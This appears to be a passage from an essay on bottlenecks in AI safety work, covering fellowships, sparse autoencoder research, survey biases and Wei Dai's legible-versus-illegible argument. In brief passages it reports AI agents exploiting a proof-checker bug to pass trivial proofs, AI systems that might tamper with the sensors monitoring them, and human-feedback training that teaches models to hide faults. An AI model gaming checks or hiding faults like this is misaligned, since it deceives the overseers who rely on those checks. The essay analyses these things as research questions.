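The expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellowship graduates in 2026 may also include some people more than once. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found 13 who had gone directly between MATS and another programme, SPAR. Even if the number of people were half the forecast, at least 1,000 would be looking for their next position in one year, many of them at organisations that already have too few supervisors. More fellowship places would help the applicants who got in, but would also increase the number of graduates competing for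 those positions.

Fellowships also need senior time. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, its largest programme so far had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and fellows could expect at least an hour with their mentor each week. A separate weekly hour for every fellow would take 1,440 hours over 12 weeks, enough to supervise six of the hypothetical team's projects for a year.

Those hours also have benefits, because fellows do research during the programme and employers get months to see how they work. MATS says this long look at candidates is why fellowships matter so much for hiring. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly and help with planning and coordination, which makes each hour of mentoring more productive.

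Training juniors can also eventually relieve the shortage of supervisors. Suppose a junior needs 20 hours of supervision a month for two years, or 480 hours. If she then supervises others for 100 hours a month, she provides that many hours in about five months. But if only one junior in five becomes a supervisor, the field uses 2,400 hours of supervision for each new supervisor, who needs two years to provide that many. The case for more fellowship places depends partly on the proportion of juniors who become supervisors, which a count of graduates doesn't show.

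Selecting applicants could take less of senior people's time. MATS's unsigned analysis *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 878 three cohorts earlier. Language models screened and scored the applications, and about 600 people advanced to the stage where mentors ranked candidates. Mentors were therefore spared around 1,600 applications, though the figures don't show how many good candidates the models rejected.

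Programmes could also share their assessments. If five organisations each read the same 200 applications, and each application takes half an hour, they spend 500 hours in total, while a single shared reading would take 100. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* proposes that programmes refer strong candidates elsewhere when they have no room for them. It also raises doubts about whether organisations would trust one another's judgement, and notes that applicants tailor their applications to each programme, so an application to one may be weak evidence of fit for another.

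### Superposition and the search for readable features

A research method can improve by every measure its developers use without doing its intended job any better. A recent example comes from interpretability. A neural network represents what it is processing as activity in its neurons. Researchers would find the network much easier to understand if each neuron stood for one concept, but a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things.

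One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features, or concepts, than it has neurons. Imagine a network with two neurons and three concepts:

| Text about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Law | 0 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 1 |

Activity in neuron 1 could mean cats or France. The network can still distinguish the concepts as long as they rarely appear together, although a text about both cats and law would look like one about France. Real networks do something similar with thousands of neurons, representing each concept as a pattern of activity across many of them.

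In 2022 researchers at Anthropic identified superposition as a central obstacle to interpretability. If researchers could not separate the concepts a network represented, they could hardly list them and check for dangerous ones.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It turns the original activity x into a much longer list of numbers, z, called latents. Then it uses the latents to rebuild the activity as a sum of fixed patterns, d₁, d₂ and so on:

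rebuilt activity = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + a constant

Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately while using few latents at a time. In the two-neuron example, it could represent a text about France with two latents, one for each neuron. A third latent for the pattern (1, 1) could replace both, so training favours giving France its own latent. Researchers then read the texts that activate each latent and try to work out what it represents.

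Two groups published promising results with the method in 2023, and many others followed, training large collections of autoencoders for open models and finding ways to rebuild the activity more accurately. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also replaced a language model's activity with the rebuilt version and measured how much worse its predictions became. It warned that one common way of scoring this test was too generous because it compared the rebuilt version with deleting the activity entirely, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

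All these measures concern one step, turning a network's activity into a list of latents. A better score helps with safety only if somebody can do more with the list than without it.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tried to measure that with probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to answer a question, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. Researchers have used probes to look for signs of safety problems, including hidden behaviour that others had deliberately trained into a model.

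The test covered 113 yes-or-no questions, mainly on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, and the core results also held on a Llama model. Ordinary probes used the model's activity directly, with five methods ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks. The autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. The autoencoders had from about 16,000 to a million latents.

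Kantamneni and colleagues then imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps whichever does best on a validation set. They tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved results on new examples. They scored probes by the chance of ranking a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. In two conditions the validation set was misleading, so they compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.

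| Condition | What varied | Result for autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 questions; average score fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unequal classes | "Yes" examples from 5% to 95% | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Changed inputs | 8 questions, with changes such as a different language | Often worse than logistic regression |

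The autoencoder probes had no overall advantage at any level of data scarcity, although the difficult conditions were meant to favour them. If one latent already represents the right concept, a probe should need only a few examples to find it.

Readable latents did help explain some failures. One question was whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", and the probe's eight latents included one that responded to mentions of living rooms and another to objects from scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the score on changed inputs by 0.024 for this question and 0.052 for another.

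In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results. When it tried to detect harmful requests, ordinary probes did better than probes built on sparse autoencoders. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Two of Kantamneni's co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, belonged to that team, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

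Defenders of sparse autoencoders replied that these tests measured the wrong use. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so researchers must already know which concept to look for. An autoencoder needs no labels and might reveal a concept nobody had thought to test. Kantamneni and colleagues mention two 2024 studies that fit this argument. One used autoencoder features to find and remove bias in classifiers, and the other found undesirable features in a model that had learned to predict people's preferences.

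Kantamneni and colleagues call such results promising but note that each examines a single case and that the comparisons vary in rigour. They also tested autoencoders on tasks closer to discovery. The autoencoders at first seemed good at finding misleading patterns and errors in datasets, but simple methods gave similar results. This only partly weakens the defence, because a dataset error is easier to find than an unexpected goal inside a model. The defence is also hard to test, because nobody can write a benchmark for a concept that nobody has thought of.

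### Was the diagnosis wrong?

Superposition makes single neurons hard to read, but it was not much of an obstacle to recognising a known concept. In the two-neuron example, a probe for cats can subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1, which gives 1 for cats, −1 for law and 0 for France. The probe can therefore find cats even though neither neuron responds only to cats. Logistic regression learns this kind of combination from labelled examples, so researchers who wanted to detect something they could already label could easily work around superposition without separating every concept.

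The original diagnosis may still be right when the goal is to discover unknown concepts. The poor results with few examples suggest that autoencoders have only partly relieved superposition, since a perfect list of the model's concepts should have helped the probes. Alternatively, the right latents may have been there, but a handful of examples was too few to pick them out from thousands. Researchers have no independent list of the concepts a language model uses, so they can't check directly whether an autoencoder has found them.

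The evidence therefore suggests that superposition was a real bottleneck, but only for one way of understanding networks. People could easily mistake it for the limit on making interpretability useful. They could have avoided this mistake once the first autoencoders existed, because probes were already a familiar technique and somebody could have compared autoencoders with them much earlier.

Basic questions about sparse autoencoders remained open in 2026. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether they do better than random baselines, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the benchmarks used to evaluate them.

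Some leading researchers now start from the intended use when they choose projects. In the MATS programme for summer 2026, Nanda proposed asking what has to happen to get from the present to where people want to be by the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work), then choosing the parts that researchers can study on today's models. His students may examine a model's internals or just read its written reasoning, whichever suits the problem. Arthur Conmy, another mentor, offered projects that compare interpretability techniques with simpler baselines on safety problems.

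Even this approach can leave out constraints outside the research. A probe that detects deception perfectly in a laboratory reduces risk only if an AI company runs it on its deployed models and acts when the probe raises an alarm.

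## The pull towards constraints that are easy to name

People can only compare constraints that somebody has put into words, and some are much easier to put into words than others. A director can say in one sentence that she is two engineers short, but she might need an afternoon to explain that her team doesn't know which of its projects matter, and she may not have noticed that problem herself. If people mostly discuss constraints that are easy to name, they may never discuss the real bottleneck, even when they are looking at the whole field.

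A constraint is easier to name when people can count it, when there is already a familiar word for it, when the person naming it works on it every day, or when a survey lists it as an answer.

### What people can count

Money, staff and computing power come in units. A donor who hears that a laboratory needs $300,000 for chips can check the price, compare the request with others and later confirm the purchase. She can't do any of this for research judgement (the ability to tell which questions deserve years of work) or for an understanding of how a result would change what companies and governments do.

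Suppose a laboratory can afford two projects a year and has eight to choose from, of which two would reduce the risk from AI. If it chooses at random, it can expect half a useful project a year. Doubling its budget would raise that to one. If better judgement gave each choice a 75 per cent chance of being useful, the laboratory could expect 1.5 useful projects a year on its original budget. Better judgement would help more in this example, but a lack of money is easier to name as the constraint because the accounts record money and not judgement.

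Todd's 2021 estimate of effective altruism's resources counted its money and its members. Nobody had a similar figure for how well people in AI safety understood the problem, although one reader of *How to turn money into AI safety?* thought a lack of understanding was the real obstacle.

Organisations can also use headcount as a proxy for a quality that is hard to measure. When an organisation says it lacks senior researchers, it partly means it lacks judgement. It can hire someone who has published for ten years, then take several more years to find out whether that person chooses projects well. Counting is more reliable when the thing counted is itself what runs out, such as hours of supervision.

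### One word for several shortages

80,000 Hours had promoted the idea of talent gaps since 2015, and some readers took it to mean that any generally capable person could easily get a job at an effective altruism organisation. In 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018), Todd accepted part of the blame. He argued that fields usually lack people with specific skills rather than talent in general, and that the more specific the skills, the harder it is to fill the post. A talent gap may therefore be evidence that most people can't easily help.

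Todd added that a typical employer accepts 1 to 10 per cent of applicants. An employer three times as keen to hire would accept 3 to 30 per cent, so most applicants would still be rejected.

For AI safety, he replaced "talent" with four descriptions:

- machine-learning researchers who understand the long-term risks, especially those who could define new areas of research
- strategy and policy researchers who can bring order to a field that has not settled its basic questions
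- people with the expertise and standing to work in influential government posts
- operations staff who could run a small non-profit or an academic institute.

Very few people could do more than one of these jobs well, so a reader who knows only that AI safety needs talent could spend years preparing for the wrong one.

Todd also gave a more exact definition that 80,000 Hours and others sometimes used. An organisation is talent constrained if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. But he noted that even this can mislead. Suppose two organisations each need one person, whose work would be worth $400,000 a year. The first needs a chief operating officer, who could otherwise donate $300,000 a year. The second needs a community organiser, who could otherwise donate only $20,000. Taking the job contributes $100,000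 more than earning to give in the first case and $380,000 more in the second. The second organisation looks far more talent constrained, but only because companies pay community organisers less.

Todd's list of specific needs includes "operations", which is a broad term. Someone asked a grantmaker which web applications might relieve the operations bottleneck at organisations working on existential risk. The grantmaker disliked the phrase and had never seen people use "operations" consistently. In the grantmaker's view, the word covered a wide range of skills that barely overlapped, and many of the tasks required great skill, yet employers hoped to find people who would accept little independence and comparatively low pay.

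On this view, each organisation had real gaps, but the field had no general shortage of a single operations skill that software or a training course could fix. Some posts may also have stayed empty because of the terms offered. The term "operations bottleneck" makes this easy to miss, because it implies that the right people don't exist.

Todd's advice to be specific has a limit. If 40 organisations each describe their vacancy exactly, the result may be 40 different shortages of one person each, and nobody could design a course for any of them. A useful description is narrow enough that one person could fit it and broad enough that several employers want that person. Todd planned to stop using "talent constraints" and name particular skills instead, but when leaders met in February 2026, they still used the broad word, saying that the field lacked talent.

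### People name the shortage they work on

Muehlhauser, who works for a grantmaking organisation, named grantmakers as the bottleneck. MATS, which trains researchers, found a shortage of senior researchers. The essay that names political will as the bottleneck recommends advocacy, and its author declares an interest in the subject.

This pattern could come from self-interest, since a person whose work relieves the bottleneck can expect more money, colleagues and respect. It could equally come from knowledge, since a grantmaker sees good proposals waiting for attention and a researcher in another organisation does not. Both explanations will often apply to the same person.

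A grantmaker's claim that grantmakers are the bottleneck may be weak evidence that they are. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the claim is true. Suppose also that 90 per cent of grantmakers would make the claim if it were true, and 60 per cent would make it even if it were false, because they face their own backlog every day. Hearing it from a grantmaker should then raise the probability only to 60 per cent.

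Researchers notice the backlog less than grantmakers do. Suppose half of researchers would name grantmakers as the bottleneck if that were true, and 10 per cent would if it were false. Hearing a researcher name them should raise the probability that they are the bottleneck to about 83 per cent. A grantmaker's denial would also be useful evidence, since it should lower the probability to 20 per cent.

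These percentages are invented, and the claim is only a yes or a no, whereas insiders can usually offer more. Muehlhauser estimated how much money a new grantmaker would move in the first year, and other people can compare that estimate with how much new grantmakers actually move. A specific prediction from someone with a stake in the answer can be better evidence than a disinterested person's general impression.

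More seriously, some constraints may go unnamed because nobody is working on them. Clay (2025), in *AI Safety’s Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, argues that existing programmes steer young people towards research and leave fewer for other essential jobs. In a survey Clay cites, 25 leaders in effective altruism said that leadership, policy expertise and media engagement were more neglected than research talent. If most newcomers train as researchers, and some of them later run the training, future programmes are likely to address the shortages that researchers notice.

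Clay calls for an independent study of how the field allocates its people. Independence would reduce the influence of self-interest, but the investigators would still have to learn about shortages from insiders, including people in jobs that the field rarely consults.

### Surveys with a fixed list of answers

Most evidence about shortages in AI safety comes from asking people. If the questions come with a list of answers, people cannot choose a constraint that is missing from the list.

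Suppose ten organisations answer a survey on whether they are short of money or staff. Three need money and three need to hire. The other four could get both money and recruits, but their managers are too busy to supervise anyone else. The survey has no option for this, so they choose staff, since managers are staff. The result is that seven out of ten organisations are recorded as short of staff. A reader might reasonably respond by training for a junior post, but another junior employee would make the problem worse at four of those seven.

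In the 2018 survey by 80,000 Hours, several organisations reported that neither funding nor skills constrained them. Todd suggested that they might instead lack management capacity or insight into their own plans, or that coordinating their existing staff might take too much effort. A survey that forced them to choose between money and people would have concealed that neither was the constraint.

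Todd's article offers a wider set of eight categories: funding, insights, awareness and support, political capital, coordination, community building, logistics and operations, and leadership and management. But all eight are things a field could have more of, so the list leaves out harmful rules that somebody could abolish, such as a cap on headcount.

Familiarity also affects what gets onto a list. In 2019, a writer who was about to join 80,000 Hours explained that its advice gave too much space to jobs at effective altruism organisations because its small team knew those organisations best. The team had not had time to investigate many jobs elsewhere, so a career could be missing from its recommendations because it was a poor choice or because nobody had looked into it.

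The grantmaker who disliked "operations bottleneck" planned to ask the best people in the field which projects were missing and to publish a summary. An open question like this avoids the list, but people answer it with whatever comes to mind first, which favours constraints that are countable, familiar or close to their own work. A good list can remind them of things they would otherwise forget, so it seems sensible to ask the open question first and then show the list, so that it can add to their answers without replacing them.

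### Alice, Bob and the streetlight

John Wentworth, whose road-trip parable favours work on the central problem, argued in his December 2024 post *The Field of AI Alignment* that the field has largely drifted towards problems that are easy to work on. The post opens with an old joke in which a policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight. The man admits he lost them in the park, but says he is searching here because "this is where the light is". Wentworth calls the same habit in research "streetlighting".

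His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two new computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each join a training programme or receive a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. After a few months she understands much better why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. After a few months he has small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

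Neither of them has behaved foolishly, nor have the funders. It is very hard to measure how much Bob's work helps humanity survive, but anyone can see that he has produced something.

Over several years, such decisions can greatly change a field's composition. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easier ones, and each year half of the first group leave, compared with a tenth of the second. After three years, about 6 people are working on hard problems and 36 on easier ones. A survey of what these 42 people need would mostly show what holds up work on the easier problems. The result would be the same whether the easier problems were a distraction or what the field should be working on, so the field's composition is poor evidence either way. Wentworth acknowledges that the easier problems could be the right ones under this model.

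He thinks selection also operates on theories of AI risk. In his example, the head of an AI company wants to win the race to AGI and consults two safety thinkers. One believes that racing is incompatible with safety. The other's views could, if read loosely, support racing in certain circumstances. The company adopts a version of the second view that is even more favourable to racing than the original.

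Selection explains why people leave hard problems, but Wentworth thinks many newcomers never properly start on them. His third character, Carol, is also studying latent knowledge. She realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, which could make its failures undetectable. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She justifies this choice only afterwards, for example by hoping that near-term AI systems will solve the harder problem.

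Wentworth blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which he says mostly attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He would rather recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree. He also wants them to form a community largely separate from the existing field, so that they encourage one another to work on the core problems.

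The post gives a plausible mechanism but little evidence of how common it is. Wentworth assumes that most of the field is streetlighting and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He admits that he is speculating about what other researchers think, and apologises to them for being unfair. Alice, Bob and Carol are invented, and he does not count how many real researchers resemble them.

His account of Carol is especially hard to test. He expects people who flinch from a hard problem to find a justification, and then another if someone refutes the first. But a researcher with good reasons for choosing a simpler problem would also defend that choice. Greenblatt replied to the road-trip post that careful work on current systems could make it safe to hand research over to AI. This closely resembles Carol's excuse about near-term AI, but whether it is an excuse depends on whether it is true,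 and examining Greenblatt's motives can't settle that.

Wentworth's remedy also fits the pattern of people naming the constraints they know. He believes theoretical problems are central, and the scarce people he identifies are those with the background to work on them. Like the grantmakers, he may have named this shortage because he has seen it first-hand.

### The case for problems people can name

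A researcher who can state a problem clearly can tell whether an attempted solution worked. Several teams can try different methods and compare results, or divide the work without first agreeing on a theory of AI risk. The automated researchers that reduced ten alignment failures relied on these advantages, because every failure had a public test.

Searching under the streetlight can be correct even when the keys are probably in the park. Suppose the man thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they are in the park and a 20 per cent chance that they are under the light. An hour's search in the right place would find them 90 per cent of the time under the light, but only 10 per cent of the time in the dark park. He therefore has an 18 per cent chance of finding them if he searches under the light (0.2 × 0.9) and an 8 per cent chance if he searches the park (0.8 × 0.1), so he should start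 under the light.

If he finds nothing, the chance that the keys are under the light falls to about 2.4 per cent. A second hour there would have about a 2 per cent chance of success, compared with almost 10 per cent for an hour in the park. He should now move to the park, or look for a torch. Similarly, a field can have good reasons to start with tractable problems and still stay with them too long. Wentworth's drunk already knows that he lost his keys in the park, so even his first hour under the light is wasted. The disagreement about AI safety is largely over how confident anyone should be about where the keys are.

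Feedback also has to be about the right thing. Developers of sparse autoencoders had clear measures and improved on them for years, yet the autoencoders rarely beat simple probes at recognising known concepts. Carol's problem is harder still, because an AI system that tampers with its sensors corrupts the feedback. If she followed the advice to choose a problem with good measurements, she would have to work on a different problem. Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, worries that solving the problems decision-makers can see may even do harm.

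One useful compromise is to turn a vague problem into one that people can name. Alice learned why latent knowledge is hard through months of work, but nobody else learns this if she just changes jobs. A short account of what she tried and where it failed would save the next person some time. It would also give a funder something tangible to judge her by, which would weaken the selection effect that drove her out.

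### Solutions that remove something

The claim that people in AI safety favour constraints that are easy to name rests mostly on argument and anecdote. A good test would record which constraints people named and which they overlooked, then track what happened when someone relieved each one. Nobody seems to have done this. But psychologists have tested the related habit of looking for things to add and overlooking what could be taken away.

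*People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) describes eight experiments in which people had to improve something. In one, a single brick at the corner of a Lego structure held up a platform, and participants had to make the platform stable. They could add bricks, which cost money, or remove the corner brick for free and let the platform rest on the layer below. The Loh Down on Science's *Less is More* reports that about 60 per cent added bricks, compared with about 40 per cent of participants who were reminded that they could add or subtract.

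In the experiments, people were also more likely to miss that removing something would help when they had only one chance to notice that adding worked badly, or when they had other demands on their attention. A busy director answering a survey about what her organisation lacks is in a similar position.

The effect does not appear everywhere. *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024) repeated the Lego task with 25 Swedish and 30 American adults. Participants showed no clear preference for adding over removing, unless people who did both were counted as adding. Most of those who added or did both were American, and most of those who only removed were Swedish. However, all participants were told that they could "add or take away" bricks and should use as few as possible. These instructions resemble the reminder that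 made adding less common in the original experiment, so the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to.

Juvrud and colleagues also designed a computer game in which players unlocked a series of doors. One group practised in rooms where they had to put blocks on a platform, and the other in rooms where they had to take blocks off. In the final room, either would work, and players' earlier experience influenced which they tried. This fits the idea that people look for the kind of shortage they have relieved before, but a few minutes of play is weak evidence about how someone with ten years in a research field diagnoses its problems.

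These findings matter most for how people ask about bottlenecks. Asking "What does your organisation need more of?" invites people to suggest additions. Also asking which rule, form or approval the organisation could drop would act like the reminder in the Lego experiment. *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (2021), a commentary on the original experiments, points out that removals should sometimes be easier to think of, because people don't have to imagine something that isn't there yet. For example, an approval step like those Coefficient Giving cut from its grantmaking already appears on the organisation's forms.

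## Removing obstacles to a goal that is not worth reaching

Whether removing a bottleneck is an improvement depends on the goal. An approval step that slows down grants may also stop a few bad ones, so a funder's reasons for making grants affect whether the step is worth removing. A manager who wants to sell an AI model this month sees a failed safety test as the bottleneck, but a colleague who wants to keep dangerous models off the market would think the test had worked.

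Before subtracting the cost, the value of relieving a bottleneck is:

value of relief = extra throughput × worth of one unit of throughput

Arguments about bottlenecks usually focus on how much extra output removing them would allow. But if each extra unit of output has almost no value, removing the bottleneck achieves almost nothing, and if the value is negative, removing it does harm.

Suppose materials became so expensive that the factory making products P and Q lost $5 on every P. An extra hour on its busiest process would let it make four more Ps and lose another $20. A manager who counted units could follow all five of Goldratt's steps and lose money faster each week. Goldratt avoided this by measuring throughput in money, and even a manager who didn't would soon see the mistake in the plant's accounts. AI safety papers have no comparable price, so a similar mistake in choosing research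 would be harder to notice.

### Output that rises while risk does not fall

Suppose an institute publishes ten papers a year. Four deal with serious risks and are worth 5 each, and six deal with minor ones and are worth 1 each, for a total of 26. The director decides that slow internal review is the bottleneck, abolishes most of it, and starts judging researchers by how many papers they publish, so they choose quicker projects. The next year the institute publishes 16 papers, 60 per cent more than before, but only one deals with a serious risk, so their total worth falls by 23 per cent, to 20.

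Even if the institute's minor papers all reached their readers, and those readers followed every recommendation, the risk would hardly change. Doubling a team's safety tests when a company's engineers have no time to act on them is a different mistake, because those tests could have been valuable if the engineers had been free.

Benchmark results can also improve without any real progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, describes a case study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures and a program checked their proofs. One agent discovered that a bug in the program let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Anyone who counted accepted proofs would have thought the agents were getting better at mathematics.

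This can happen without anyone cheating. The automated researchers were doing what their score rewarded when they produced a method that worked well on one prompt-injection benchmark but barely helped on a related one.

### Are fellowships internships for AI companies?

A training programme can easily count the people it places in jobs. One leader who answered the survey before the February 2026 summit thought that most AI safety fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs", meaning the companies that build the most advanced AI. The complaint is partly that donors are paying to train staff for some of the world's richest companies, and partly that some of these people may make AI more capable. The leader added that this was fine, but that the field should be doing more.

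Safety staff inside AI companies can do useful work that outsiders can't, such as testing a model before its release, influencing how the company trains it, and explaining a neglected risk to the colleagues who make decisions. The number of fellows placed at these companies doesn't show how many of them do this work.

Suppose a fellowship places 20 people at AI companies. Each one who works on safety adds 3 units of value, and each one who speeds up the development of more capable AI subtracts 1. If ten work on safety, the programme's total value is 20 units. If only five do, it is zero, and if only two do, it is −12. The programme could report 20 placements in all three cases.

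These values also depend on who the company would have hired instead. If that person would have been equally good, the placement changes little apart from the fellow's own career. A programme that wants to know whether more places would reduce risk could ask its alumni two years later what they are working on, and ask their employers how hard the posts were to fill.

### Wei Dai's argument about legible problems

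Work that makes AI systems safer could still do harm if it removes the last reason to delay deploying them. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, divides safety problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can understand them. These people are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while a legible problem appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well deploy the system anyway or let others do so. Wei Dai notes that real problems fall on a spectrum between the two.

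The argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders hold back a powerful AI system while they can see serious problems with it.
2. When researchers solve those problems faster, leaders deploy the system sooner.
3. Illegible problems don't hold leaders back, so any that researchers have not solved by then remain in the deployed system.
4. Faster work on legible problems therefore leaves less time for illegible ones.

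Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems, like work on making AI more capable, has low or even negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe. Making an illegible problem legible is "almost as good as solving it", because leaders will then wait for a solution. It may even be a better use of time than working on the solution, since developers are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise.

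In the hypothetical timetable below, researchers solve an illegible problem in year 8. Leaders deploy the system once it is ready and they can see no unsolved problems.

| Situation | System ready | Legible problems solved | Deployment | Years missing for the illegible problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 6 | 2 |
| More people work on legible problems | Year 4 | Year 4 | Year 4 | 4 |
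| More people work on legible problems, but the system takes longer to build | Year 7 | Year 4 | Year 7 | 1 |
| Leaders come to understand the illegible problem | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 8 | 0 |

If the system takes until year 7 to build, extra work on legible problems does not bring deployment forward, because leaders have nothing to deploy before then. The argument is therefore itself a claim about a bottleneck, and it applies only while legible safety problems are what is delaying deployment.

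The last row also implies that once leaders understand a problem, solving it brings deployment forward, which may be harmful if other illegible problems remain. Wei Dai advises researchers to watch for the point when leaders understand their problem and to change direction then, even though the natural thing would be to carry on.

When readers asked for examples, Wei Dai named AI helping terrorists build biological weapons as a problem already legible to most AI companies. At first he gave no examples of illegible problems, saying that most readers would misunderstand them or dismiss them as unreal. He later pointed to open philosophical questions that matter for AI, and published a list of problems he had tried to make legible. One commenter suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason. Another offered the example of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly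 lose influence as AI systems take over more of what society does. A third replied that some groups find this problem obvious while others think it disappears once AI systems are under control.

One reader who had recently spent time on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats involving AI reported caring slightly less about protecting against them after reading the argument. If the argument is wrong, this kind of change could do harm, because a biological attack can kill people whether or not anyone solves the problems that nobody has noticed yet.

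### Would leaders really wait?

A commenter on the post called its first step "the halt assumption" and doubted it. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok publicly called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown that it had a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic safety problems.

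Wei Dai answered a similar objection by restating the argument to cover only problems that are likely to hold up deployment in practice. This version is harder to refute but much less useful as guidance. It no longer counts against work on every problem that leaders can understand, so a researcher has to find out which problems companies would delay deployment to solve.

Some work on legible problems probably doesn't affect when dangerous AI arrives. Wei Dai had long wanted more philosophers in alignment but felt uneasy on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on it, and the post grew out of an attempt to explain that feeling. One commenter thought that if Carlsmith did not work on Anthropic's model specification, the document that describes how its models should behave, the specification would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, because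 Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down over a poor specification. If that is right, Carlsmith's work would make the system safer without leaving anyone else less time to work on other problems.

The same commenter argued that legible problems are often easier to solve. Researchers can learn most from experiments shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when they can reproduce the problems in real models. By then, leaders can probably see those problems too. The post compares equally tractable problems, but the real projects a researcher must choose between are rarely equally tractable.

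### Relying on other people to respond badly

Another commenter distrusted the form of the argument, which is that people shouldn't do something plainly good, such as making a model safer, because others will respond by doing something bad. The commenter thought the case against capability research fits this form less well, since a capability researcher directly builds something dangerous.

Wei Dai replied that capability research also does harm only if other people respond badly, for example by deploying a system before it is safe or failing to secure it. A theoretical advance may be several steps away from any dangerous system. Anyone who accepts that capability research can be harmful should therefore accept that safety research could be harmful in the same way.

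This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects the argument only because of its form, but the two kinds of work still aren't equally risky. A method that stops a model from helping with biological weapons has a direct safety benefit to weigh against the time lost if deployment comes sooner. Making the same model better at biology has no such benefit, and may do direct damage as well as bring deployment forward.

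### Legible to whom?

One reader pointed out that "legible" is "a two-place word", because a problem can be legible to some people and not to others. Many people in AI safety know enough about the risks to think that nobody should build superintelligence yet. The public and most politicians don't, so even the central risk is illegible to them. On this view, a person who explains existing research to politicians is already following Wei Dai's advice.

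Wei Dai agreed that some people were doing this implicitly, but thought they did it badly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had moved from research to public outreach, focused on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI. If somebody announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no reason to keep waiting, even though other serious problems remained. This suggests explaining the known problems to leaders and also telling them that unknown ones probably exist.

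Because legibility depends on the audience, two researchers can accept the argument and choose opposite work. Another commenter compared the argument with a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. As the commenter understood the talk, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies are not yet working on but will probably recognise by the time they are about to deploy transformative AI, so that solutions are ready when the companies want them. A researcher who follows this approach may study practical ways to control AI systems, while Wei Dai would prefer philosophical problems that executives may never notice. They disagree mostly about what executives will understand without help.

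Research can also change how legible a problem is. A commenter observed that if attempts to protect models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) keep failing, this supports a more cautious policy. Work on a legible problem could then delay deployment, at least until someone succeeds. Deployment can also teach people about the problems. Some researchers expect the problems to become more apparent to everyone as AI grows more capable, and think the release of ChatGPT has already had this effect.

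### Human feedback and the arrival of chatbots

Years before Wei Dai's post, people in AI safety were arguing about whether safety work had removed an obstacle to commercial AI. Their main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers to the same request and a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer. The developer then trains the original model to give answers that the second model rates highly.

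In 2022 OpenAI reported the results of applying this to GPT-3, a large language model that often continued a user's text when the user wanted it to follow an instruction. OpenAI called the new models InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85 per cent of the time. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released that November.

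Critics accused researchers who cared about safety of solving a problem that had kept language models from becoming popular products. ChatGPT's success then attracted money and competitors, which left less time to prepare for more dangerous systems. One commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* was more worried that people who make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, and gave training on human feedback as the central example. The usual explanation is that this training rewards a model for whatever its judges approve of, so the model may learn to hide a fault instead of avoiding it.

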